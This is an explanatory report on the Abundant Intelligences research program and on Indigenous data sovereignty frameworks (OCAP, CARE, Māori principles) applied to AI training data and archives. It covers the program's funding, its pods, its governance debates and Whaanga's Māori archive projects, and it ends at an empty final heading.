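# Abundant Intelligences on Indigenous Data Sovereignty, Language Technology and AI Governance

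## The program and the data principles it adopted

Abundant Intelligences is an international research program that studies how artificial intelligence (AI) could grow out of Indigenous knowledge. Its directors are Jason Edward Lewis, a Hawaiian and Samoan professor of computation arts at Concordia University in Montreal, and Hēmi Whaanga, a linguist at the School of Māori Knowledge of Massey University in New Zealand. Most team members are Indigenous. The team thinks AI researchers work from too narrow an idea of intelligence, one that fits a lone individual pursuing goals and leaves out kinship, place and obligation.

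Testing a different idea in working software requires training data, which is the text, sound or images from which engineers build a machine-learning model. For the communities in the program, this data could be songs, genealogies, recorded speech and knowledge of particular land. Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about their people, lands, languages and knowledge. Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez (2024), in *Abundant intelligences*, call it central to the program's operations and name two existing sets of principles as its foundation. One is OCAP (Ownership, Control, Access and Possession), which First Nations in Canada developed. The other is CARE (Collective benefit, Authority to control, Responsibility and Ethics), which an international Indigenous network published in 2019.

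### Funding, pods and partners

Abundant Intelligences gets most of its money from the New Frontiers in Research Fund, a Canadian federal fund for risky interdisciplinary work. According to the fund's *Indigenous-Led AI*, the grant is worth more than 22 million Canadian dollars. The Government of Canada (2023) announced it on 25 April 2023 as one of six awards, in a competition with a ceiling of 24 million over six years. Press accounts often round the grant up to 23 million, and a figure of about 17 million is probably the same grant in US dollars. The program's website lists the funding term as 1 March 2023 to 28 February 2029. The grant is not renewable, according to *New Frontiers in Research Funding*, a short guide to the competition.

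The program also has two smaller grants. The American MacArthur Foundation gave $500,000 in 2023 as flexible support over three years and seven months, according to its *Concordia University* grant page. New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) funds that country's share of the work. Its *Catalyst* page lists one million dollars from 1 June 2024 to 31 May 2028, with Massey University as host and Whaanga as the contact.

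The directors planned to spend the first two years mainly on joining Indigenous and mainstream research frameworks, the next two on imagining future systems, and the last two, which begin in March 2027, on technical problems in AI itself. In *Making space for Indigenous AI*, Lewis told The Eastern Door, a Mohawk community newspaper, that the team had spent most of a year "putting the plumbing in place" by hiring staff and writing policies. Much of the practical evidence about Indigenous control of data therefore comes from participants' other projects, which have other funders.

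The research happens in pods, local groups that each work with particular Indigenous communities. Lewis's reason for the arrangement is that researchers find it easy to announce a collaboration with a community and then not carry it out, so most of the work should take place close to the people concerned. The program began with three pods:

- a Blackfoot and Mohawk pod at the University of Lethbridge in Alberta;
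- a Hawaiian pod at the University of Hawaiʻi, which is designing decision tools for soil health;
- an Aotearoa (New Zealand) pod in Wellington, whose members hold wānanga, intensive Māori forums for discussion and learning, on community marae.

By October 2024 the program had four pods. The new one, at Bard College in New York State, works with Lakota communities. Lewis and colleagues hoped to have at least six pods eventually. The team has also grown, from 37 co-investigators and collaborators when the grant began (University of Hawaiʻi, 2023) to 48 later listed on the program's website, at 13 universities and research institutes and 8 community organisations.

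The community partner most relevant to language technology is Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand. Abundant Intelligences' *Partners* page describes it as the collective property of five iwi (tribes): Ngāti Kuri, Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rārawa and Ngāti Kahu. The program's website lists Te Hiku as a co-host of the Aotearoa pod, while the 2024 paper lists it as a supporter. Te Hiku's data licence and speech models come from its own projects. Another partner, the Native BioData Consortium, is a group of Indigenous scientists and bioethicists who keep biological samples on Cheyenne River Sioux Tribe land so that tribal jurisdiction gives the donors extra protection.

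Abundant Intelligences has kept data sovereignty on its agenda. Its *Call for Applicants* advertised a postdoctoral post in the subject. In July 2026 it held a two-day gathering in Montreal with Mila, the Quebec AI institute. More than 230 people attended, and Mila's *Building on Year One* (2026) lists data sovereignty, including the need for Indigenous-owned infrastructure, as one of three themes that attendees kept returning to.

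### Why the claim is collective

A hypothetical tribal archive consists of 300 hours of tapes that a university linguist recorded with elders from one First Nation in the 1970s. The elders told family histories, sang, and explained where to gather medicines. Most of them have died, and the tapes are in the university's library. A company now asks the library for copies to train a speech recogniser.

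Privacy law and copyright give the nation little protection. Privacy law protects identifiable people as individuals, and that protection is limited after they die. New Zealand's Privacy Act 2020 generally covers only the living, and Canada's federal Privacy Act stops covering people twenty years after their death. Copyright goes to whoever wrote a work or made a recording, here probably the linguist or the university, and it expires after a fixed term. It also covers the recording but not the knowledge in it, so someone who listens to a tape and then goes to the place where the medicine grows does not infringe copyright.

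Yet the tapes also contain information about living people who never signed anything. An elder who recites a genealogy speaks about every family in it, and she cannot consent on their behalf. Removing her name does not help either, because the harm can fall on the group. In the best-known case, researchers at Arizona State University began taking blood samples in 1990 from members of the Havasupai Tribe, who understood that the study was about diabetes. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and some of their conclusions contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. Removing names would have protected individual donors but not the Havasupai as a people. In 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 and return the remaining blood.

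The argument for collective authority is also political. Indigenous peoples claim to be self-governing, and governments keep records and decide who sees them, so on this argument Indigenous peoples should do the same. Article 31 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) supports this with a right to maintain, control, protect and develop cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, though a declaration does not bind states as a treaty does. Collective authority also requires somebody to speak for the group, a problem that privacy law mostly avoids. An elected council, hereditary leaders and the elders' grandchildren may want different things done with tapes of the elders.

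### OCAP

OCAP came out of a health survey. First Nations and Inuit organisations set up the survey after the Canadian government launched three large longitudinal surveys in 1994 that left out First Nations people living on reserves. The health survey's national steering committee worked out the first three principles in 1998, and possession was added later. The First Nations Information Governance Centre, a non-profit, now holds the trademark and maintains the definitions. BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* (2026) traces OCAP to a long history of federal misuse of data to surveil, exploit and even erase information about Indigenous communities.

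*Ownership* means that a community owns its information collectively, just as a person owns personal information. In the example, the nation would own the information on the tapes, regardless of the library's paperwork for the reels.

*Control* covers every stage of research and information management, from the first plan to what happens to the files afterwards. The nation would answer the company's request itself and could refuse the speech recogniser while approving a dictionary for its own school.

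*Access* means that First Nations must be able to get information about themselves wherever it is held, so the library would have to give the families usable copies. It also means that First Nations have the right to decide who else may see their collective information, so the nation might restrict the tapes about medicines to its own members.

*Possession* is physical custody, and it makes the other three enforceable. The master recordings would move to a building or server that the nation runs. This is the most demanding of the four and the most practical, because whoever holds the files receives the subpoena, the records request or the offer from a buyer. Krystal Tsosie, a Diné (Navajo) geneticist at Arizona State University, made a similar argument at the July 2026 gathering, calling for research models that keep samples and data on ancestral lands.

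OCAP binds outsiders only where a research agreement, an ethics board or a First Nation's own law gives it force, because it is not a statute. It is specific to First Nations. Inuit and Métis, the other two Indigenous peoples that Canada's constitution recognises, have their own approaches.

### FAIR and CARE

CARE is a response to the FAIR principles, which Mark Wilkinson and colleagues published in *Scientific Data* in 2016. Under FAIR, research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data and software) and reusable. Research funders and the open-data movement quickly adopted the principles. FAIR data need not be open, because a dataset behind a login can comply if the conditions of access are clear. But all four requirements describe properties of the data, so the library could satisfy FAIR in full without contacting the nation, by giving each tape a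 permanent identifier, converting it to a standard format and attaching a clear licence.

Indigenous researchers objected that principles for easier data sharing ignored history and differences in power. They began drafting a complementary set at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, in November 2018. An Indigenous data sovereignty group within the Research Data Alliance, an international body for data sharing, finished it, and the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published it in September 2019. The drafters wanted data managers to apply both sets together.

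*Collective benefit* requires designing data systems so that Indigenous peoples gain from them. If the company's recogniser works, the nation should get something it values, such as transcripts of its own tapes or a share of the income.

*Authority to control* covers a nation's right to govern its data and to have a say in how the data represent its people. For example, the nation could correct a catalogue that files a sacred song under "folklore" or lists a place under its colonial name.

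Under *Responsibility*, those who work with the data must show openly how their use of it supports self-determination, and they should help build local skills and support Indigenous languages. The company would report back and might train young members of the nation to do the transcription.

The *Ethics* principle puts the rights and wellbeing of Indigenous peoples first throughout the life of the data, including in later uses that nobody foresaw. The elders recorded in the 1970s could not have agreed to machine learning, so their consent forms would not settle whether the tapes may be used for it. The catalogue entry for each tape should record what the speakers did agree to.

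OCAP and CARE both cover control, but OCAP focuses on a community's hold on its data, while CARE adds duties for outsiders and addresses who benefits. CARE has no equivalent of OCAP's possession principle, so a library holding a community's tapes could follow CARE conscientiously and still keep them. Under OCAP, it would have to hand them over. Lewis and colleagues adopt both frameworks in their passage on data sovereignty but do not say there which should prevail when the two conflict.

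### Māori data sovereignty

Māori data sovereignty is the same claim made by Māori about Māori data, based on Māori law and custom and on rights under the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi. The treaty's Māori text guaranteed chiefs full authority over their lands, villages and treasures, and advocates count data among these treasures. Te Mana Raraunga, a network that Māori researchers and data specialists formed in 2015, defines Māori data as digital or digitisable information or knowledge about or from Māori people, language, culture, resources or environments. In 2018 it published six principles, which the table applies to the same archive, now supposing that the elders belonged to an iwi.

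| Principle | Meaning | What it would require for the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Rangatiratanga | Authority | The iwi controls collection, use and reuse; the files stay in New Zealand wherever possible |
| Whakapapa | Relationships, genealogy | Each recording carries its own history: who spoke, to whom, where and why |
| Whanaungatanga | Obligations | Archivists answer to the speakers' families and communities as well as to their employer |
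| Kotahitanga | Collective benefit | The iwi gains from any use, and its members gain skills |
| Manaakitanga | Reciprocity | Users obtain free, prior and informed consent and avoid analysis that demeans the group |
| Kaitiakitanga | Guardianship | Tikanga (customary practice and its values) guides access, and Māori decide which recordings to restrict |

Under the principle of whanaungatanga, Te Mana Raraunga wants individual rights, including privacy, to be balanced against those of the group, and it accepts that collective rights will sometimes prevail. For example, a granddaughter who wants a tape sealed might be overruled if her hapū (a kinship group within the iwi) disagrees. The network does not specify who would decide such a case. Its position on storage is more flexible than OCAP's, because it prefers that data be kept within the country but does not insist on physical custody.

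The Māori Data Governance Model of 2023 turns such principles into guidance for government departments, which hold a great deal of Māori data. Tahu Kukutai, a demographer and a founder of Te Mana Raraunga, wrote it with six colleagues for Te Kāhui Raraunga, a trust that works on data for a national forum of iwi leaders. They set out eight pou, or pillars, of work:

- workforce and capacity
- infrastructure
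- collection
- protection
- access, sharing and repatriation
- use and reuse
- quality and system integrity
- classification

Most of these headings would apply to a state archive that held the elders' tapes. Its managers would classify the recordings with the iwi, agree who may reuse them, and plan the return of copies or originals. The Model is non-binding guidance, so its effect depends on whether agencies adopt it.

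Sources show that Whaanga has applied such ideas as co-director of Abundant Intelligences, as co-author of the paper that adopted OCAP and CARE, as the contact for the New Zealand grant and, outside the program, in archive projects with Māori communities. Whaanga wrote none of these frameworks. OCAP came from the health survey's committee, and Te Mana Raraunga issued its principles in the network's own name. Whaanga is not an author of the Model or of the 2020 article in which CARE's drafters explained their work.

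## What participants argue about training data and AI governance

Lewis and colleagues give the fullest account of the program's position in a paper published online in October 2024. According to The Eastern Door, the paper outlines research and writing that the team did for its successful funding application, so it is mostly a plan. It uses no data and reports no results. Like the guidelines, essays and speeches discussed below, it is evidence of what participants believe, but not of whether their ideas work.

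The paper devotes one paragraph to data sovereignty. The team notes that machine learning needs a great deal of data, which researchers have historically collected with little regard for the people it came from. The team wants communities to benefit from sharing data for AI research while keeping control of it, and is developing data management frameworks to make that possible. Its stated priority is that participants understand what AI developers might do with their data, and the pods are responsible for teaching them. This matters because consent to "AI research" could allow the same tapes to be used to train both a speech recogniser and a system that imitates a dead elder's voice.

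### Six phases and the point of control

The team works in six phases, which are meant to be sequential but overlap in practice. Suppose the First Nation with 300 hours of tapes asked a pod to help it build a speech recogniser for its own school.

1. *Understand*: researchers listen to community members and build trust. The nation might explain that certain songs belong to one family.
2. *Imagine*: community members, artists and scientists work out what technology could do with the knowledge. They might want searchable tapes but no synthetic voices.
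3. *Formalize*: the team identifies the main concepts and relationships in the knowledge and encodes them in a form that a machine can read.
4. *Develop*: engineers use the result to build datasets, models and algorithms.
5. *Implement*: the team tests prototypes, and knowledge holders criticise them. A recogniser that garbles family names would go back for more work.
6. *Integrate*: the community takes the technology into its own practices, here the school's language lessons.

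Lewis and colleagues expect to apply their data sovereignty work in the formalize phase, with methods for restricting each community's knowledge to the uses it has specified. They don't explain why control has to take effect there, but there is a technical reason. To formalize the tapes, somebody digitises the reels, cuts the sound into clips a few seconds long and matches each clip to a transcript. An outsider who wants the knowledge then needs only a copy of the folder, where before they needed the reels, the language and probably an introduction to the family. Once engineers have trained a model on the folder, each recording has influenced millions of the model's numerical settings, so deleting a clip from the folder doesn't change the model. The dependable way to remove the clip's influence is to train the model again without it. The nation therefore has to decide which uses it permits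 before training starts, and preferably store those permissions with each clip.

Some control has to come even earlier, because a researcher who learns in the first phase where a medicine grows can't unlearn it. Lewis and colleagues mention safeguarding data sovereignty in that phase, but they don't describe an access system or withdrawal procedure for any of the six phases.

### Cultural property agreements

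For the legal part of the plan, the team would write cultural property agreements jointly with communities. Communities would keep the rights to their cultural property, benefit directly from whatever others derive from it, and share executive decision-making power over its use. Lewis and colleagues offer the agreements as one protection against researchers extracting traditional knowledge for Western science and commerce at communities' expense, as they have in the past.

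A share in decisions gives a nation less control than OCAP would. Under OCAP, the nation itself would answer a company's request for the tapes, whereas a nation with one vote among several could be outvoted. Lewis and colleagues do not say whether a community could veto a use, or what would happen to a trained model if the community withdrew. Contracts also generally bind only the people who sign them, so if the university published the recogniser, a company that downloaded it would have made no promise to the nation. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty. They expect "challenging discussions" about whether participants may share Indigenous knowledge even within the program, and they list the uneasy fit between that knowledge and Western intellectual property law among the program's risks.

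### The 2020 position paper

Many of these ideas predate the program and appear in the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), which Lewis edited after two workshops in Honolulu in 2019. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, was the main funder. Thirty-five people from Australia, New Zealand, North America and the Pacific, most of them Indigenous, accepted invitations. On its website, the working group traces the founding of Abundant Intelligences to the workshops.

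On the first morning of the workshop, the participants discussed the misuse of traditional knowledge and agreed to keep the audio recordings internal. They also agreed that everyone would review the paper before publication, so that knowledge meant only for the people present would stay with them.

The paper has seven guidelines for designing AI, which its authors labelled version 1 because they expected communities to adapt them. The fourth recommends that rules for the "use, role and rights of AI entities" grow out of Indigenous protocol, meaning a community's customary rules for starting and maintaining relationships. Some of these rules might apply to one community and others to many, including non-Indigenous ones. The mention of rights reflects a question from the workshops about whether AI systems should have a place among a community's relations, as animals and rivers may. Governance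 in this sense includes people's obligations towards a system as well as their power over it. The third guideline, which is easier to translate into ordinary policy, is that AI systems developed by, with or for Indigenous communities should be accountable to those communities first.

Under the seventh guideline, communities must control how others solicit, collect, analyse and use their data, and they decide when to protect it and when to share it. The working group wanted designers of all AI systems to respect this, not only those working with a community. It also called for a fundamental review of "ownership" and "property", because both concepts come from non-Indigenous legal orders. Notes from the first workshop include the view that people are guardians of data rather than its owners.

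This is in tension with the later paper, which adopts OCAP, whose first principle is ownership, and proposes *property* agreements. One way to reconcile the two is for communities to speak of property with outsiders, whose courts recognise it, and of guardianship among themselves. Lewis and colleagues do not discuss the change.

In *AI*, an essay in the same collection, Whaanga takes up a question that Professor Rangi Matamua asked at a meeting of cultural and technological experts in New Zealand, whether AI is a revolution for Indigenous peoples or their new coloniser. Whaanga borrows from the Kenyan writer Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o the idea that political and economic control is never complete without control of how people see themselves. AI might add to that control by speeding up cultural homogenisation, at a time when at least half of the world's languages could disappear by 2100. Whaanga's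 example of modern colonialism is Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested millions of Facebook profiles without permission. The example is good evidence that companies take data without asking, but it gives little support to the larger claim about how people see themselves.

Whaanga also reviewed the many international codes of AI ethics and found that they rarely discussed Indigenous rights, with the exception of a report for the Australian Council of Learned Academies. The essay does not answer Matamua's question, and it ends with a demand that Indigenous peoples help write global principles and standards for AI.

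### Policy and the July 2026 gathering

By 2024 that demand had become one of the program's aims. Lewis and colleagues want to build a group of Indigenous people who can advise governments on AI ethics, regulation, education, research funding and commercial use. Their paper does not propose a specific law or regulator.

Other organisations are also working on policy. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance (GIDA), which published CARE, has issued a communiqué on AI. According to the University of Waikato's *Indigenous AI* page, it calls for Indigenous leadership, transparency, ethical safeguards and impact assessment. GIDA's *GIDA IDSov and AI workshop* page describes a three-day meeting in Mexico for members of Te Mana Raraunga, Te Kāhui Raraunga, the First Nations Information Governance Centre and similar networks. In May 2026, the Indigenous technology newsletter Animikii News River reported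 that Mila and CIFAR had formed an Indigenous AI Advisory Circle.

A federal minister heard some of these arguments at the gathering that Abundant Intelligences organised with Mila in July 2026. According to BetaKit, the Diné geneticist Krystal Tsosie said that companies in health research often use data from Indigenous communities to develop a product and then make it too expensive or too hard for those communities to get. Besides storage on ancestral lands, Tsosie wanted community members to set the research questions and developers to make community benefit the goal of the design. Storage alone would not solve the problem, because a company could keep and analyse every sample on tribal land and still charge whatever it liked for the resulting test. The community would also need terms on price or access.

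Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI and digital innovation, acknowledged "scar tissue" between the federal government and Indigenous communities over the use of data. Mick Elliott, a doctoral candidate and Mila fellow, gave Solomon braided sweetgrass, a sacred herb, and said it came with a "great weight and responsibility". BetaKit does not report that Solomon promised any legislation or funding.

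Participants in Indigenous Pathfinders in AI, a seven-week course that Mila runs, also presented prototypes. Landlens uses public data to analyse the cumulative effects of land development. SAI Cheese is an app for preventive dental care, and Portage, a platform for schoolteachers, is trained on cultural knowledge. All are meant to run inside the community that uses them, with no data leaving its network. Ali Lang, who helped create Portage, called its data governance layer "our foundation".

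These are course projects, so they show that small teams can design for local control, but not that the tools work reliably in use. Mila describes SAI Cheese as a way to generate health data that benefits Indigenous communities. Even with local storage, someone has to combine members' records to learn anything about a whole community, and the community must decide who does this.

### Who may speak for a collective

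The program places authority over data with communities by adopting OCAP and CARE, but its paper does not specify who within a community exercises that authority, including who signs agreements.

Kevin Shedlock, a Māori computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, goes further than the program. In The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025), he rejected individual ownership of data as a very Pākehā (New Zealand European) idea. He said information about a whānau, hapū or iwi is "inherently collective" because many people hold it at any one time. Lewis and colleagues lay down no such general rule. Shedlock's view also makes the problem harder, because if forty cousins hold a genealogy, any of them could give it to a company and any of them could object. He wants somebody in the community to vouch that knowledge is truthful, which again requires the community to agree on who that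 should be.

The working group responded by leaving the decision to each community. Its members wrote that they spoke neither for their own communities nor for Indigenous peoples in general, and that no single Indigenous perspective exists. They warned developers not to treat the guidelines as a substitute for a relationship with a particular community. This is a good answer to a company that wants one signature to cover everybody, but it is less helpful to a nation whose council and families disagree about the tapes, although any government signs contracts on behalf of people who voted against it. The agreement could at least require the council to hear the families whose relatives appear on a recording before deciding.

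The program faces a similar problem because its pods work with many peoples. Lewis and colleagues concede that these relationships may be hard to maintain across cultures, distances and institutions.

### Whether control conflicts with open research

Scientists share data to check each other's work, and engineers pool it to build better models. If an Indigenous nation keeps its recordings on its own server, outsiders can't freely do either with them. In *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2020), Carroll and colleagues describe a tension that Indigenous communities feel between protecting their rights in data and supporting open data and machine learning. In *Governance of Indigenous data in open earth systems science*, Jennings, Jones and colleagues ask what processes would allow scientists to do both.

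The usual reply is that control and openness are compatible. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) still describes CARE as a complement to FAIR, and in 2020 the working group asked for open data principles to be developed further rather than abandoned.

In practice there is quite a lot of room for compromise. The nation could publish a description of the tapes, let researchers apply for access and allow an independent tester to run the recogniser on its server. Medical researchers already work with patient records in much this way. Lewis and colleagues also hope to develop training methods for languages with little data, and a team can publish a method without publishing the recordings behind it. Even with these compromises, a few studies would never happen, and the people who lose out may be Indigenous, such as speakers of a related language whose recogniser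 would have improved with the extra recordings.

### Whether data rules matter if the design is wrong

In November 2026 the journal *Science* published an editorial by Running Horse Collin, a member of the Oglala Lakota. Coyne (2026) quotes it at length in *Is indigenous science really science?* to attack it. Running Horse Collin argues that there "cannot be an indigenous AI within the current AI framework", whoever holds the data. One reason is that developers train models to treat Western science as the standard for judging Indigenous concepts. Another is that Lakota science begins with an ethical purpose, the preservation of life, while a model produces statistically weighted output without any such purpose. If this is right, a nation could own every recording of its elders and still get a system that distorts what they meant.

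Lewis and colleagues agree with much of the diagnosis. They open their paper by asserting that AI's problem is one of epistemology, or what counts as knowledge, rather than ethics. They reject a narrow idea of intelligence, and their main example is the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as a single agent's capacity to reach its goals in many different settings. They also think engineers wrongly assume that text can be separated from its context.

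Participants disagree about whether anyone can change the design. The formalize phase depends on translating contextual knowledge into structured data, and Running Horse Collin holds that this cannot presently be done faithfully. Lewis and colleagues admit that the gap may be too wide to bridge, and call this their most significant risk. Suzanne Kite, who is also Oglala Lakota, is among those trying to change the design. Chronogram reports that Kite directs the Bard College pod's research center, which received $500,000 from the US National Endowment for the Humanities in 2024. Kite's draft protocol for building computer hardware, in the 2020 collection, follows the steps for building a sweat lodge.

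The objection matters more for some tasks than for others. A speech recogniser turns sound into text and does not have to assess whether the elder is right. A chatbot that answers questions about medicinal plants has to select, summarise and often judge information, so applying a Western standard could do real damage. A nation that controls its tapes can allow their use in the recogniser and refuse it for the chatbot. This keeps its knowledge out of a badly designed system, although data rules don't fix the design itself.

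In a commentary in *American Ethnologist*, Charles Menzies, an anthropologist at the University of British Columbia, argues that who controls a technology matters more than its inherent nature. A short story by Michael Running Wolf in the 2020 collection suggests a limit to this view, since Indigenous control would not by itself rule out surveillance. The story is set in a future sovereign Hawaiʻi where all visitors must use an AI guide. The state penalises other languages in most public settings and uses social credit scores to encourage respectful behaviour.

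Coyne, an evolutionary biologist, argues from the opposite position and denies that a separate Indigenous science exists. In his view, a traditional claim becomes knowledge only after someone tests it by modern scientific methods. That standard is fair for the Hawaiian pod's soil tools, because people can check their advice against harvests and soil samples. It doesn't help decide who should control a recording of a family's genealogy, because the family's claim to the recording does not depend on a scientific test.

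### Whether to build AI at all

Some critics want less AI because of its energy use and the colonial relationships behind its production. They could fairly ask why Abundant Intelligences, which shares these concerns, is building more. Lewis and colleagues recognise the tension with calls for "decomputerization" but think both sides want just and sustainable technology. They argue that staying out of AI leaves power with the people who already have it.

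Lewis told The Eastern Door, "We're not boosters." He said AI is going to happen anyway, and the team would rather "create our own table" than ignore it. He also told the New Frontiers in Research Fund that this is arguably the first major technological revolution in the West that Indigenous peoples have the capacity to help shape fully. At the July gathering, Running Wolf, co-founder of Mila's First Languages AI Reality program, acknowledged that AI may look unattractive after what large companies have done with it. He said the goal of greater Indigenous representation "isn't to contort ourselves, so that we break ourselves." Sapignoli and Hudson (2026) likewise describe Indigenous groups that adapt and reconfigure AI to fit their own priorities.

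Lewis is surely right that a boycott by small communities would not stop the industry, but that doesn't show that taking part will change it, which is the program's larger ambition. The argument for taking part is stronger for tools that a community wants for itself, such as a recogniser for its own archive, though even those run on commercial hardware. The working group's sixth guideline extends ethical evaluation to the whole life of a system, from the extraction of its materials to their return to the earth, under a rule of doing no harm that few computers on sale today would satisfy.

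Lewis also accepts that not everybody agrees with him about engaging with AI, and he acknowledges in his paper that many Indigenous communities are sceptical about sharing knowledge with universities and companies. The program's own principles entitle them to refuse, and a nation that keeps its tapes out of AI altogether is exercising data sovereignty just as much as one that trains a recogniser on them.

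## What Whaanga's community archive projects report

Hēmi Whaanga had been working on digital archives with Māori communities for several years before Abundant Intelligences won its main grant. *Tikanga in technology* (Whaanga, Hudson and Anderson, 2025), a final report for the University of Waikato, describes that work. It covers software that people have used and decisions that communities have made, so it is better evidence than a plan. But the authors are assessing their own projects, and they had no comparison group, such as a similar community with an ordinary archive.

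### How the three projects relate

The report draws on three projects with different funders. One of them, Ātea, built the software. It grew out of a 2018 workshop at which Rikirangi Gage, a leader of the iwi Te Whānau-ā-Apanui, imagined talking to his descendants as a hologram in 200 or 300 years' time. Science for Technological Innovation (SfTI), one of the New Zealand government's National Science Challenges, funded it. Whaanga and colleagues date Ātea to 2020–2024, but SfTI's *Ātea* page gives 2018 to June 2022 and a budget of NZ$4.2 million. The later end date probably includes two follow-on projects that had funding to March 2024. SfTI's *Ending with impact* page on iwi data lists NZ$1,264,907 for the project on archives and language tools, and its *Ending with impact* page on virtual wānanga lists NZ$1,570,564 for the other.

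Tikanga in Technology, which MBIE funded separately, studied how Māori customary practice should shape data systems. In its Indigenous AI strand, Whaanga, Petera Hudson and Tiriana Anderson developed protocols for archives that use AI, based mostly on experience from Ātea.

Abundant Intelligences was the last of these projects to start, and it recruited many of the same people. It has their expertise, but the archives described here are Ātea's work.

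### An archive organised by kinship

The computer scientists David Bainbridge and Te Taka Keegan led the work on the archive software. They connected Greenstone, an open-source program for digital libraries, to cloud services to create a searchable collection of speech, text and images. Related tools transcribe speech and add the macrons that mark long vowels in te reo Māori.

Their main addition was access rights based on iwi, hapū and whānau. These groups form a hierarchy, so an archivist can open a recording to a whole iwi or to one family within it. The software checks which groups users belong to when they log in, and one person can belong to several. Whaanga and colleagues think this goes beyond what Western content management systems provide. Many ordinary systems also let a user join several groups, so the advance is probably that the structure matches how Māori communities already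 hold knowledge.

For outsiders, the team adapted the "data capsule" from the HathiTrust Research Center (HTRC), which American universities set up to study a huge collection of scanned books. A capsule is a virtual machine, a computer simulated by software inside a larger one. Researchers can bring text into an HTRC capsule and run programs on it, but they can take out only the results, after a review. For example, a scholar can count how often novelists used a word without taking away a copy of any novel. Ātea's engineers worked on extending the concept to sound and video, which need more computing power.

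Suppose the elders' tapes belong to an iwi with two hapū, one on the river and one on the coast. On one tape, an elder from the river hapū explains where her family set eel traps. The river hapū decides that its members may hear the tape, researchers may only analyse it, and the rest of the iwi may know it exists.

| Person | Membership | What the archive allows |
|---|---|---|
| Mere | River hapū through her mother, coast hapū through her father | Listen to the tape |
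| Mere's cousin | Coast hapū only | Read the catalogue entry |
| A university linguist | None | Run programs on the tape inside a capsule |

Being able to record more than one hapū matters to Mere because a system that allowed only one per person might list her under her father's hapū and lock her out.

The linguist wants to know how long the elders held their vowels. An archivist loads the tape into a capsule, and the linguist writes a program that measures each vowel and produces a table of lengths in milliseconds. Someone from the river hapū checks that the table contains no speech or place names, then releases it. The linguist can publish the averages without learning where the traps were.

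A real archive would need stricter rules than the book collection. HTRC lets researchers see the capsule's desktop, and a linguist with the same view could play the tape and record it on a phone, so the archive would have to disable playback. It would also need a policy on trained models, because if the linguist trained a speech recogniser in the capsule and took it away as a "result", the hapū could no longer remove the tape's influence from it. Whaanga and colleagues don't discuss these problems. They report no study carried out in a multimedia capsule and no test of whether somebody could get past the controls.

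Software can't determine who belongs to a hapū either. People who know the genealogies have to confirm that, and when families disagree about a tape, the archive can only enforce what they agree on. Participants at a 2019 meeting that SfTI co-hosted asked whose tikanga should govern Māori data. One suggestion in SfTI's *Māori Data Futures Hui* (2019) was to start with a single version that everybody could accept and revise it later. Access by kinship group is more flexible because each hapū can set its own rules from the start.

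### The Maniapoto recordings

One follow-on project built a prototype archive for Maniapoto, an iwi in the west of the North Island. The team returned more than 1,000 audio files and put them on a network-attached server, a storage device that people reach over a local network. It also made an app for collecting metadata (descriptive information about each item) and digitising documents and images.

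The app is important because access rules depend on metadata. An archive can't restrict a song to one hapū until somebody has recorded whose song it is. If each file took ten minutes, describing 1,000 recordings would take about 170 hours.

Keeping the files on a dedicated server is close to OCAP's idea of possession. Participants at the 2019 meeting had similarly argued that Māori cannot govern data they do not hold, and some wanted databases on marae, the communal grounds and buildings where Māori communities meet. However, SfTI said the follow-on platform could run on outside infrastructure such as Google's cloud. That might suit a hapū with no technician, but a foreign company would then hold the files, and the hapū would have less control over them.

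The return of the recordings is one of the firmest results in the report because it has already happened and the iwi is using the files. It is less clear how much control Maniapoto gained. Whaanga and colleagues do not say who had the recordings before, who maintains the server, or whether the previous holder kept copies, which Maniapoto's access rules would not cover. SfTI was due to close in June 2024, and someone must keep paying for backups and new disks. A report written eight months later could show that the arrangement was workable, but not that the iwi would still control its files in ten years.

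Other communities are still deciding how open to make their archives. In April 2024 Anderson attended a meeting where about 40 people from three Ngāti Rereahu marae discussed how they might open up their grassroots digital archive.

### The test at Te Rau Aroha marae

Ātea's other main partner was Te Rau Aroha marae in Bluff, at the southern end of the South Island. According to SfTI, 80 percent of people born in Bluff now live elsewhere, and the project aimed to let them visit the marae through virtual reality.

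The technologists wanted to begin by scanning the meeting house, Tahu Pōtiki. The marae's leaders instead gave them the story of the navigator Tama Rereti, which the marae's chair, Bubba Thompson, had already put into a book. Whaanga and colleagues describe this as a test. If the team understood and cared for the story to the leaders' standard, it could then work on the house and the genealogies connected with it.

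The chosen story was already published, so the marae had little to lose if the researchers handled it badly. It also let the leaders see how the team worked before allowing anything more sensitive. Thompson invited the researchers to bring their families to the marae so that both groups would know who the others were.

The team built a detailed 3D model of the house, recorded storytellers explaining the walls, and brought people in Bluff, Dunedin and Christchurch together inside the virtual building. Some users felt uncomfortable when they noticed their avatars wearing shoes indoors. Others wondered whether they should have had a formal welcome before their first visit, and a master's student, Laurie Lloyd-Jones, later built a virtual welcome. *Respecting and Protecting Cultural Values in an Indigenous Virtual Reality Project* explains that protecting a place like this involves protecting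 the customs people follow there.

The leaders decided at each stage how far the work could go, and they let it continue. This is good evidence that they accepted the arrangement, but weaker evidence that the test created the trust. Whaanga belongs to Ngāi Tahu, the iwi of the area, and the report calls people at the marae "our uncles, aunties, cousins". The chairs of the marae and the local tribal council were also named investigators on the project. Researchers without those ties might need much longer, or might fail. *Ātea Presence*, by Regenbrecht, Park and colleagues, also evaluates the system, but Thompson co-wrote it, so it isn't an outside assessment either.

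Thompson has since died. The team had recorded him in 3D, and people wearing headsets have heard him speak inside the virtual house. Whaanga and colleagues mention processes for sharing, access and control, but don't say what terms now apply to those recordings.

### Temara's protocols

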